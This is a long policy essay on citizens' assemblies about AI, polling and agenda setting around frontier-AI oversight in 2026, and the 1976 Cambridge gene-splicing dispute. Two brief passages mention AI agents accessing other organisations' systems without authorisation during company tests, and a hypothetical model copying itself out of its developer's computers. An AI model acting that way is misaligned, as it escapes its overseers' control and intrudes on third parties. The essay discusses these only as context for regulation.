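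Some members drop out before or during an assembly. In data from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada, Assos and colleagues found higher dropout among young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people without stable housing and people with the least education. Organisers therefore choose alternates in advance, but they have to guess who will be missing. To prevent dropout, the Belgian organisers arranged child care, interpreters and hotel rooms, and paid each member €320 after the last weekend. Only three of the 60 members left. The fees for a full panel would total €19,200, probably a small part of the cost of three weekends with professional facilitators.

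Members then enter a learning phase, in which they hear from experts and question them. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an extensive process that members complete before they write joint recommendations. In Belgium, the learning phase overlapped with the discussions. Members first saw demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, in fields from health to defence, and chose the themes they wanted to explore. On the second weekend, they rotated between small groups on those themes. On the third, they heard experts' comments on their draft, revised it and voted on each of its nine key messages. All nine passed almost unanimously, though one member abstained on a message he agreed with because he felt he'd had little chance to join the debate.

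The Ada Lovelace Institute's *The Citizens' Biometrics Council* (2021) reports what 50 people in the UK recommended on technologies that identify people by their faces, voices or fingerprints. The institute, which researches data and AI, collected statements from several small groups and published them as a range of conclusions, without a vote. One group wanted the technology to be 99% accurate for police use and 95% elsewhere, and another wanted 100% everywhere. This approach preserves minority views that a vote might have removed, but readers can't tell whether five members or 45 supported a statement.

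### What matching can and can't repair

Most people invited to a citizens' assembly don't accept. In Belgium about 7% did, which Democracy Technologies (2024), a news site on public participation, described as a large proportion for this kind of recruitment. The people who accepted were a self-selected group, even though the invitations were sent at random.

In an example with invented numbers, organisers invite 10,000 people at random to an assembly on AI. Forty percent have a degree, and 30% of both graduates and non-graduates are very worried about AI. Graduates are twice as likely to accept as non-graduates with the same level of worry. Very worried people are three times as likely to accept as others with the same education.

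| Group | Invited | Share who accept | Accept | Average seats on a panel of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates, very worried | 1,200 | 15% | 180 | 22.5 |
| Graduates, less worried | 2,800 | 5% | 140 | 17.5 |
| Non-graduates, very worried | 1,800 | 7.5% | 135 | 33.75 |
| Non-graduates, less worried | 4,200 | 2.5% | 105 | 26.25 |
| Total | 10,000 | 5.6% | 560 | 100 |

Graduates make up 57% of the 560 volunteers, so a simple draw would select too many of them. The organisers correct this by reserving 40 of the 100 seats for graduates, which matches their share in the census. But 56% of the volunteers are also very worried about AI, and the quota doesn't change this because the share is the same among graduates and non-graduates. The panel would have about 56 very worried members, compared with 30 in a true cross-section of the population.

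Such a large distortion is possible only because so few people accepted. If 9,000 of the 10,000 had accepted, very worried people would have made up between 22% and 33% of the volunteers, however keen they were to take part. With 560 volunteers, their share could be anything from zero to 100%.

Matching on education can also correct the panel's mix of opinions, but only as far as education explains those opinions. Suppose that worry has no effect on who accepts an invitation, and that 45% of graduates and 20% of non-graduates are very worried, which again averages 30%. Then 34% of the volunteers would be very worried because they include too many graduates, and the education quota would bring the panel back to 30%.

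Organisers can also ask people their opinions at registration and set quotas for the answers, if a survey has measured the same opinions in the population. The Ada Lovelace Institute similarly chose members partly for their attitudes to the use of data. The Belgian criteria covered language, region, age, sex, social and economic situation, origin and the right to vote, but not attitudes. On the first day, the Belgian members rated their interest in AI at 4.2 out of 5 on average, and their agreement that it has many useful applications at 4.9. They may well have been keener on AI than most Belgians, and asking a random sample the same questions would show by how much.

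The EU has tried recruiting door to door, which may persuade people who would ignore a letter. For its latest citizens' panel, recruiters from the Sortition Foundation visited homes in randomly selected places in all 27 member states, according to the European Commission's *Shaping the future of democracy in Europe*. People could still decline, and the organisers drew the panel only from those who were interested.

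### Four panels and their questions

Two of the four panels had a general subject, and the other two had a narrower one. The British healthcare panel worked for the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body that the UK medicines regulator set up in 2025.

| Panel | Organiser | People and time | What it had to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' Biometrics Council, UK, 2020 | Ada Lovelace Institute | 50 people, 60 hours | What is or isn't OK in the use of biometric technologies? |
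| Citizen panel on AI, Belgium, 2024 | Belgian foreign ministry | 60 people, three weekends | How should AI develop in Europe, what are its risks and opportunities, and what should European players focus on for the next five years? |
| Deliberation on AI in healthcare, England and Wales, 2026 | Health Foundation, with the polling company Ipsos | 75 people, three workshops | What should regulation aim for, how should it weigh accuracy, speed and equity, what makes it trustworthy, and what safeguards does it need? |
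| European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience, 2026 | European Commission | About 150 people, three sessions | How can Europe strengthen its democracy? |

The Biometrics Council is a citizens' assembly only in a loose sense. A market research agency recruited its members to fit a list of criteria, without a lottery. The institute sought a wide range of perspectives instead of statistical representation. The institute also held separate workshops for people from ethnic minorities, LGBTQI+ people and disabled people, because biometric systems often affect them more and public debates often leave them out. At least one member of each workshop also sat on the main council.

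### One call for a regulator with "teeth"

Some members of the Biometrics Council wanted a single independent body to combine governance and oversight, because there were "too many bodies" working on biometrics already. It would license uses of the technology after considering which data a company wanted, why it wanted them and how it would store them. Companies that broke the rules would have to pay compensation. The members' model was the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in Britain. Other statements on oversight included:

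- an independent body, with "all major players involved", to oversee the development and use of biometrics and the law on them
- no large-scale use until the necessary laws are in place
- a Biometrics Act that Parliament reviews every year, with prison as a possible penalty
- an ethics committee with members from across society, which would have to publish its findings
- a register of users, overseen by a broadly representative group that includes members of the public

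The first item on the list describes a different kind of regulator from the one with licensing powers. If "all major players" includes the companies that sell facial recognition, those companies would help run the body meant to control them. Another statement was that neither business nor government should lead the writing of the law. The Council therefore agreed more on the need for outside control than on who should exercise it.

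The members complained that there were too many bodies, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights made the same argument about fragmentation in AI oversight generally six years later. The members were considering a narrower subject, in which the ICO and two specialist commissioners already had a role. They knew about these officials but still thought that nobody was in charge. Anyone who favours a coordinating body over a new regulator would have to explain why it would work better than that arrangement did.

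### Stronger powers without a new regulator

The Belgian panel made several suggestions about oversight but did not ask for a dedicated body with powers of its own. It said the EU should be able to force companies to withdraw an AI system from the European market if they misuse the technology or break European rules. It also wanted the EU to be able to check the data companies use to train their models. It suggested that a European working group, which members compared to the annual UN climate conferences, could monitor how governments apply the AI Act and keep citizens informed. The panel published all three suggestions as "avenues to explore", separately from its key messages.

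Before the panel met, EU negotiators had agreed in December 2023 on the AI Act, which gives the Commission this kind of market power over general-purpose models. The working group would have been weaker than the EU's AI Office because it would have monitored the Act but not enforced it.

The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union reports that members were surprised to learn that the AI Act treats deepfakes as low risk, and wanted to move them to the high-risk category. They also wanted only EU political actors to apply the rules, so that responsibility would not be split among many bodies. That is an argument for centralisation, though they didn't name an institution.

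The members' view of experts might count against an independent agency. They wanted governments to have neutral, independent and public advisers who know as much as the industry does, but they wanted elected politicians to make the final decision and be open about how they use the advice. A regulator that could ban a model against ministers' wishes would not fit easily with that view, although politicians could still write the law under which it acts.

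The healthcare participants concentrated on how a regulator should work. According to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, their ideal regulatory system would put accuracy, effectiveness and human oversight first, match its demands to the level of risk, and not rely only on approval before a product goes on sale. After hearing from experts and studying real uses of AI, they wanted supervision to continue once hospitals are using an AI product, which matters for the choice between the drug and nuclear models.

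The commission also heard from 26 people whom health services often fail to reach: young people, unpaid carers and people with learning disabilities. They wanted governance to be shared, independent and accountable, with a role for clinicians, regulators and charities. People with learning disabilities set clear limits on the use of AI for high-stakes decisions, and carers wanted a way to stop a system that causes harm. Either a new regulator or the existing one could count as "independent", so these views don't favour one over the other.

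In an open consultation for the same commission, 77% of the patients and members of the public who replied thought the present rules were too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents thought they were too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. The consultation recorded this disagreement between groups with different interests, but not how either would respond to the other's reasons. Unlike the consultation, the workshops required their 75 participants to weigh safety against speed themselves. Those participants were a very small part of the commission's evidence, which came from more than 12,000 people, according to the government press release *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*.

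The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience produced 23 recommendations over three months. The Brussels Times describes four groups of proposals, on lifelong learning and participation, openness in political decisions, information and technology, and solidarity between generations and social groups. The technology proposals concern reliable information, safer online spaces and media literacy. Members discussed AI alongside social media, inequality and preparation for crises, so they can't have had long to compare ways of overseeing AI companies. According to the European Commission's *Share your views and help shape EU policies*, their second session was online, and there have been nine such panels so far, with 1,300 participants in total.

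### How much the organisers steered

The harshest criticism of the Belgian panel comes from Petit and Oleart (2026), two researchers who attended all three weekends. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, they use "citizenwashing" to mean an exercise in which an authority appears to consult citizens but gives their views no real chance of changing its plans. They argue that the panel mainly built support for existing EU policy, which large technology companies had helped to shape.

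Part of their case is that the question asked how AI should develop, which left members little room to say that some of it should not be developed at all. The organisers had also steered members towards a broad vision of the future and away from telling the EU what it should or shouldn't do, because they feared that specific advice would soon be out of date. This may be the simplest reason the panel didn't propose a regulator.

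The choice of experts is a second concern. More than 40 took part, mostly from research, consulting and business, but Petit and Oleart note that trade unions and critical digital rights groups were missing. The organisers changed the mix of experts for the last weekend to "re-balance" the discussion, because they thought members had been too negative about AI.

That change makes the panel's most striking figures hard to interpret. Between the first and last day, members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. The organisers presented this as proof that citizen panels transform their members. But the panel had no control group, and the organisers had picked the last experts partly to correct members' criticism. Members might have become more trusting whichever experts spoke, as people did in the Norwegian deliberative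 poll, but the Belgian figures are not enough to tell.

The critics go too far if they mean that members simply repeated the organisers' views. The final text contains passages that few technology companies would have written. It calls the concentration of AI in a few companies a danger to democracy, suggests taxing AI profits and fining suppliers whose applications fail tests of their value to society, and devotes one of its nine messages to the technology's environmental costs. Petit and Oleart could also observe only the French-speaking small groups, although they found similar arguments in both languages. The organisers' influence is easier to see in what the panel left out, especially the question of whether companies should build certain systems.

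The same researchers followed an earlier European Commission panel, on virtual worlds, in which the question had a similar effect. In 2023, the Commission asked 150 people what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds". Only one of their 23 recommendations mentioned binding legislation, and only one mentioned penalties for companies.

The Ada Lovelace Institute asked a more open question, and the phrase "what isn't OK" invited members to object. But in 2019 the institute had called for a halt to facial recognition until proper rules were in place, which is close to the Council's statement that nobody should use biometrics on a large scale before Parliament legislates. It also chose the evidence and speakers, with advice from an oversight group. The speakers included the Biometrics Commissioner and the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, and the holders of both posts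 had argued publicly that the law was no longer adequate.

Outside events may have had as much influence as the speakers. In August 2020, during the Council's long pandemic break, the Court of Appeal found "fundamental deficiencies" in the legal framework for police use of facial recognition. Members who returned that autumn to write recommendations had good reason to think the existing system had failed. Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute questions legality of facial recognition in UK* reports that the institute later also recommended an independent regulator for biometrics. It may have taken the idea from the Council. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public* reports that the ICO went back to the members in November 2022 to ask for their views on its plans.

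The four questions in the healthcare deliberation took both AI and regulation for granted, and none asked who should regulate. That was reasonable for a commission whose job was to advise on medical regulation, but a government can therefore infer nothing from silence about a new body. The question for the European panel, whose subject was democracy, did not ask who should regulate either.

### A day with stakeholders in Edinburgh

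In spring 2026, 99 people spent a day at the Edinburgh Futures Institute discussing AI. They came from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls the event a stakeholder assembly, meaning its organisers mainly brought together people with a professional or other direct interest in AI.

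Such people need less preparation, as their proposals show. Participants wanted private companies to have access to Scottish health data only if the companies could demonstrate a public benefit, and they asked the UK government to clarify who is legally responsible when AI contributes to a harmful medical decision. Randomly selected citizens might have needed a weekend to learn that these problems exist. But the 99 participants mostly work with AI policy, data or public services, so their views can't show what the public would accept, and one day left them little time to change their minds.

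One of the main recommendations was that the UK government should set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. Oliver Escobar, who designed the event, is a professor of democratic innovation, so the result may partly reflect his interests, just as the British biometrics panel may have reflected its organiser's. Even so, people who already have access to officials thought the general public should have more of it.

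### Very little about advanced AI

Almost all of these panels' recommendations are about AI in everyday life or in a particular sector. Members discussed cameras in shopping centres, doctors who rely on software, jobs, schools and fake images. The Biometrics Council finished more than two years before ChatGPT came out. Even the Belgian panel, which was asked the broadest question about AI, spent its time on topics such as work, health, democracy and the environment.

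The Belgian members said that humans must keep the final decision in medicine and the ultimate responsibility in war. These statements concern situations where a doctor checks a diagnosis or an officer checks a target. They don't address losing control of AI, as when an advanced model copies itself out of a company's computers during a test, because nobody may know then that there is a decision to check. The members also compared AI to nuclear weapons when they called for global agreements, but the topics they listed for those agreements were ethics, climate impact and social justice.

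They could hardly have gone further, because the organisers had deliberately left out explanations of how AI works. The organisers believed that citizens bring social and human expertise to a panel, not technical expertise. That is defensible for a panel on AI at work, but members of a panel on loss of control would have to learn at least why a safety test can miss a dangerous ability and why developers can't fully predict what a new model will do. Stanford's 2025 forum on AI agents came closer to that subject, but it didn't cover oversight of the companies either.

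The Biometrics Council's case for a licence, real penalties and independence from industry would still apply to advanced AI, because it isn't specific to facial recognition. But its members were thinking of harms that people can notice and complain about, such as a camera that misidentifies a black shopper. With advanced AI, the first harm could happen inside a laboratory, and the public might hear of it only if the company chose to tell them. People who know this might want a stronger regulator than the Biometrics Council did, or might decide that only specialists could run one.

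An assembly could ask who, if anyone, should be able to stop a company from training or releasing an advanced AI system. Its members would first need some technical teaching, and would then need to hear the case for leaving the decision to the company, a court, an existing department or a new body. They could then discuss how many safe models they would be willing to delay to stop one dangerous one.

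## How public discussion puts AI oversight on the political agenda

Polls and citizens' assemblies can influence a decision only if some authority is prepared to make it. Politicians ignore most subjects most of the time. Agenda setting is the process by which they come to treat a subject as one that government must decide, and AI went through much of it in 2026. Companies, their employees and campaign groups did most to raise the question of who should control advanced AI, while in the United States AI became an election issue mainly because of people who lived near planned data centres.

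### Kingdon's model

The political scientist John Kingdon set out the best-known model of agenda setting in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington to explain why officials suddenly take up a subject after neglecting it for years. He concluded that a recognised problem, an available solution and a favourable political moment develop more or less separately, and that government is likely to act only when they coincide.

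In Kingdon's sense, a condition becomes a problem when people decide that government should fix it, often after a statistic gets worse or a disaster attracts attention. Plenty of bad conditions last for decades because nobody thinks government should act. For a long time, the chance that an AI system might act outside its developer's control was a condition that mainly specialists discussed.

The solution has to be ready in advance. Specialists work on proposals for years, and the ones that survive are practical, affordable and acceptable to the people who would vote on them. Many specialists have a favourite proposal long before there is demand for it, and wait for a problem it could solve. A licensing regulator and compulsory testing before release are proposals of this kind.

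An election, a change of government or a shift in the public mood can create an opportunity to advance a proposal. Kingdon called this a policy window and warned that it may not stay open for long. He used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who spend time or money connecting their proposal to a problem while the window is open.

Kingdon also found that presidents, legislators and other prominent figures largely decide which subjects get attention, while less visible specialists write the policy options. The public could therefore get AI discussed and still have little say in whether the government creates a new regulator.

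The model is more useful for describing how events unfolded than for predicting them, because it's easy to say after a law has passed that a policy window must have been open. It is still useful for asking what was missing when nothing happened.

### Who moved first in 2026

Legislators and their expert advisers developed several plans for AI oversight before most politicians had recognised the problem, and without a mass campaign to support them. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, creating an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers of frontier models. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had finished its hearings by February 2026, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in June.

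In the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had accessed other organisations' computer systems without authorisation during tests. According to Mynet's Turkish-language report *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, the OpenAI incident did a lot to alert legislators to the danger. It seems to have had less effect on the American public, whose fear of catastrophe hardly changed.

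Citizens could hardly have raised this problem first, because the incidents happened in tests they couldn't see. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the Commons committee that called for a separate regulator in November listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses. As long as reporting is voluntary, companies have considerable control over when legislators learn of a problem.

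Employees of AI companies had published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July. Insiders can describe risks that outsiders don't know about, and politicians find it hard to dismiss them as ignorant of the technology. But former employees told the Commons committee that contracts and the prospect of losing money can discourage staff from raising concerns.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, followed in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed to match Anthropic's commitment to accept such evaluators. Amodei thus helped define both the problem and the solution, and governments could support all three proposals without creating a new regulator.

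The campaign group ControlAI acted as a policy entrepreneur, drafting the UK superintelligence bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* explains that the bill would ban AI systems that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the authorities, and would let the government monitor and restrict "precursors" to them. ControlAI also advised on the American bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The day before Sobel introduced his bill, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told an audience in Westminster, including MPs, that there was a serious chance of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

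More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, but the government answered that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills that individual MPs introduce rarely become law. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, this one was likely to make little progress after its second reading, scheduled for 13 November, because ministers didn't support it. But MPs often use such bills to put pressure on the government, and the campaign may have had some success in doing so.

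Another attempt came from the House of Lords, where Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to include a power to halt a runaway AI system, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government rejected the idea, then in October proposed its own addition to the bill, a power to inspect AI companies. Parliamentary pressure seems to have helped, given the timing, though ministers were also reacting to the incidents.

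On 5 October the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risk. The broadcaster KSAT reported that the witnesses included people from AI companies and recently departed employees. Such a hearing can let insiders speak to the press and to residents who would never read a technical report, even though a city council can't decide whether a frontier model is safe to release.

States can do more than the federal government. New York has its new office, and Illinois and California have laws on AI audits. Democrats controlled the governorship and legislature in all three states when they acted, so supporters didn't face the divided government that makes a federal law difficult. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* counts more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the last two state legislative sessions. Cato, a libertarian think tank, fears that state rules on developing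 models will in effect become national ones.

### How much AI mattered in the midterms

The November midterm elections tested whether public concern about AI had political force, and the answer depends heavily on how pollsters asked voters about it. Pew Research Center asked about 16 issues separately in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies, poll shows* (2026) describes a survey of roughly 100,000 voters for the Associated Press. Nazzaro and Frazin report results from NBC's exit poll in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, and the Cato Institute cites two other polls.

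| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Share naming AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote | Less than 1% |
| Gallup | Rank of AI and data centres among 11 issues | 10th |
| Pew Research Center, October | Share calling AI very important to their vote | 44%, 11th of 16 issues |
| AP Voter Poll | Share calling AI a crucial factor | About 25% |
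| NBC exit poll | Share calling AI and data centres a crucial or a major factor | 23% crucial, 33% major |

These results don't conflict, since a voter can call several issues major factors but can call only one the most important. NBC's two figures add up to a majority, but about nine in ten AP respondents said the same of the cost of living. The rankings are more useful to a legislator who has time for only a few large bills.

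An issue may not change anyone's vote even if voters call it crucial. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, most people who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed one, and they still voted mainly for Republicans. Cato notes that voters who called AI and data centres an important factor were more likely to choose the Democrat in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi. That would be true even if AI had changed no votes, because Democrats already cared more about AI. In Pew's survey, 54% of people who supported Democratic candidates called AI very important, against 34% of those who supported Republicans.

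Ohio had the most prominent campaign on the issue. Democrat Sherrod Brown ran ads calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio", and won. But 55% of Ohio voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, about the same as in the whole country and close to the 53% in Mississippi and 57% in Texas. These figures don't show that Brown's ads made the subject unusually important to people in Ohio. The ads may have made voters blame Husted for data centres without making the subject more important to them.

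Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored members of Congress on their AI policy positions and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "boosters". To judge whether support for AI contributed to these losses, readers also need to know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters. If that share was also close to 87%, support for AI would not explain who lost. The best comparison would be between Republicans in equally competitive districts.

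Even if AI was the most important issue for a full 1% of voters, and all of them switched from the Republican to the Democrat, the margin would change by two points, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. That could decide a close House race, but it could not explain Republican Senator Darline Graham's defeat in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

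However, AI may also have affected votes through issues that ranked higher. Annie Andrews ran ads that called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and accused her of neglecting living costs. Lori Lodes of the campaign group Climate Power told reporters that data centres had "defined affordability" for people. A voter who feared that a data centre would raise her electricity bills might have told a pollster that her main issue was prices, in which case the rankings understate AI's effect.

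Climate Power commissioned an exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The group has an obvious interest in that result, and voters can prefer a party on an issue without changing their vote over it.

AI was clearly prominent in the campaigns and probably helped Democrats in some races, but it is unlikely to have caused their national victory. The results are even weaker evidence of what voters think about an oversight body. People who voted against Graham could have been opposing a building, high prices or Trump, and few voters could choose between candidates who differed only on who should test frontier models.

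### Industry money on both sides

Most of the direct election spending on AI policy came from two networks of super PACs, both funded partly by people who made their money in technology. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Its rival, Public First, wants stricter rules and has received money from Amodei. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million.

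The largest contest between Public First and Leading the Future was a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June. One candidate was Alex Bores, whose main achievement was designing New York's AI law. He lost, even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. However, primary candidates agree on most things, and voters may not have had AI in mind.

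The victory cost Leading the Future a planned $25 million donation, which Brockman cancelled because OpenAI employees objected so strongly. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed the two networks' election filings up to late October and found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular the technology was.

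Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that a group linked to Leading the Future made one large, late expenditure of $4.8 million on Graham's campaign in South Carolina. These sums are also small compared with the political spending of individual technology billionaires. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, though he had many aims besides AI policy.

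Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so it is misleading to compare its record, with at least 41 of 48 candidates elected, to Public First's ten of 17. Leading the Future's support also did not guarantee loyalty. It spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed.

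Its money may still be useful in Congress, where blocking a law is easier than passing one. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so opponents of a new regulator can stop a bill with 41 senators or a president willing to veto it.

### An ignored petition and a successful protest

A petition on the UK Parliament's website called for an urgent national citizens' assembly on AI and said the government must enact all of the assembly's recommendations. It closed on 24 September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*. Petitions need 10,000 signatures for a government response and 100,000 for Parliament to consider a debate.

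In Kingdon's terms, the petition offered a solution at a bad time, ten months before the incidents that alarmed legislators. The demand was also abstract, because a citizens' assembly is a procedure and signatories couldn't know what it would recommend. Another petition on the same website, which asked for watermarks on AI-generated content and a ban on using people's likeness without consent, had 3,084 signatures. This petition was also far short of 10,000, but it concerned a harm that people can imagine suffering.

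One petition is weak evidence about public interest, because most petitions fail unless an organisation promotes them. The letter supporting Sobel's bill had almost as many signatures from members of Parliament as this petition had from the whole country. A campaign with staff and a drafted bill can get politicians' attention without first winning a large public following.

Protests against American data centres had a large following and a decision to influence, because companies need land, water and permits that local officials in many places can refuse. According to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser*, thousands of people went to municipal hearings to object. More than 500 jurisdictions had approved bans or temporary halts before the midterms. In November, by Truthout's count, voters passed 40 of 41 local restrictions, including a ban that 82% supported in Alhambra, California.

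The protests also crossed party lines. *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (Levy, 2026) describes how data centres had moved further into rural areas, where conservative farmers and ranchers joined environmental groups because both feared for the water supply. In New Mexico an environmental group challenged permits for wells that would supply a $165 billion complex for Oracle and OpenAI. The group argued that the state had ignored its own rules on notifying the public, a dispute residents could join without knowing anything about AI models.

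| | Petition for a citizens' assembly | Protests against data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Who could say yes | National government | Often a local council, a state agency or voters |
| What a person could lose | Uncertain, and shared with everyone | Water, quiet, farmland, money for electricity |
| Deadline | None, apart from the petition's own | A hearing, a permit or an election |
| Result | No response | Hundreds of local bans and moratoriums |

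Data centres give people something tangible to oppose, and some opponents had worries beyond the buildings themselves. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that the buildings represent both rising energy prices and voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI. But a protest against a data centre targets the decision to build it. A town that refuses one has made no rule about the models that would have run there, and the company can build elsewhere. Even a national halt to construction wouldn't settle who should inspect the models already in use.

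### Does low-priority concern move legislators?

Many political scientists would expect concern about AI to achieve little while voters rank it so low. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of takeover rules in Europe and Japan, Pepper Culpepper argued that business usually gets its way when most voters aren't paying attention, because politicians then hear mainly from lobbyists, who know the subject better than they do. Few voters follow a subject as technical as an oversight body's legal powers.

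Consistent with this argument, Congress has still not passed a law on advanced AI, even though large majorities of Americans have wanted more AI regulation for some time. A senator who votes against a new regulator can expect most voters to judge her on prices and healthcare instead.

Data centres made politicians change their positions quickly. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas went from promoting his state as the centre of AI development to announcing that it would stop issuing new data-centre permits. An internal memo from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee called data centres an "anchor" around Husted's neck. The memo is better evidence than a speech because its writers had no reason to flatter voters. Abbott lost anyway, and his opponent accused him of pausing permits "in name only", which suggests that voters don't necessarily reward a late change of position.

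A national ranking of issues also misses local differences. Pew found that 61% of voters disliked leaders who supported data centres near them, while 8% liked such leaders. AI can rank 11th nationally and still decide an election in a county where a company wants to build a data centre. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than pro-AI spending. If they believe him, they may overestimate the electoral danger and act as though AI decided the election, whether or not it did.

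The claim is therefore right about federal legislation so far, but too strong as a general rule. Concern moved politicians when voters could connect it to their own lives and to a named official. Voters don't yet make that connection with oversight of frontier models. After the Democrats' victory, Senator Ed Markey promised many subpoenas for technology executives, and a Democratic majority can hold hearings without Trump's consent, though passing a law would be harder.

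### Do citizens react to an agenda that others set?

A mathematician at Anthropic claimed in November that he had used the company's Claude chatbot to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. Nobody had verified the claim when Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in a social media post that superintelligence was arriving and that humanity might lose control of it. Representative Yassamin Ansari and Senator Sanders responded the same day by calling for a pause in advanced AI development, according to Common Dreams. Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, agreed with much of Wang's warning but complained that public debate follows the AI industry's lead. He wanted companies to stop training new frontier models so that society could "deliberate broadly".

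Most of the 2026 sequence supports Fithian's complaint. Companies disclosed the incidents, their staff and executives warned about them, and a campaign group wrote the British bill. Even the failed petition relied on the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction within 30 years. Someone who had never heard Hinton or Amodei might not have thought of extinction.

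The protests are the main evidence on the other side. AI companies and the president wanted people to welcome data centres for the jobs and tax revenue, but residents of both parties refused. They chose their own grievances and made politicians respond. The fight over Bores also showed that the industry has no single agenda to impose. People were already worried about AI before the 2026 incidents, although earlier expert warnings probably contributed to that worry.

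Kingdon's distinction between subjects and options explains much of the disagreement. Citizens helped make AI a subject politicians had to discuss, but specialists wrote nearly all the options for overseeing advanced models. Sanders is trying to connect the two. He wants the new Democratic majority to pass both a national moratorium on data centres and the measures in his superintelligence bill. Cato objects that communities should decide their own land use and that their votes don't justify a national ban. People who voted to protect their water supply have not endorsed Sanders's position on superintelligence, though polls suggest that many of them might support it.

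*Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) suggests that the public choose values and priorities and that experts find workable ways to carry them out. Rose works on AI at IBM and used to work at Meta, so he knows how companies consult people, but he also has a professional stake in wider acceptance of AI. His proposal would give citizens more influence than they had over the British bill. But if they could choose only among problems they already knew about, the result in 2026 could have been a regulator that was strict about electricity and water but had no right to see what happened during a model's training.

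## What authorities and companies do with public input

In December 1976, a panel of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recommended how to control a new kind of genetic research. Within seven weeks, the city council had turned almost all of the panel's recommendations into law and created a body to enforce them. This is the clearest case of citizens' deliberation producing a dedicated oversight body, and public exercises on AI have achieved much less.

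### A dispute over gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to move genes from one species into another, usually a bacterium, with a technique they called recombinant DNA. They didn't know whether an altered organism could make people ill if it escaped. Leading researchers voluntarily paused some experiments in 1974. The following year 155 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume the work under safety rules. Most were molecular biologists. Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, counts only three lawyers and one medical ethicist among them.

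The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds medical research, then wrote guidelines with four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4. A P3 laboratory needed controlled access and low air pressure to keep air from flowing out. In spring 1976 Harvard planned to convert two rooms into a P3 laboratory with $500,000 from the NIH. Some Harvard biologists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, read about the plan in a local newspaper.

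The dispute was partly about who had written the rules. According to Lipson's *The Cambridge Model* (2003), critics doubted that a research agency should set limits on research when most of its members were likely to identify with the researchers. The guidelines also covered only work that the NIH funded.

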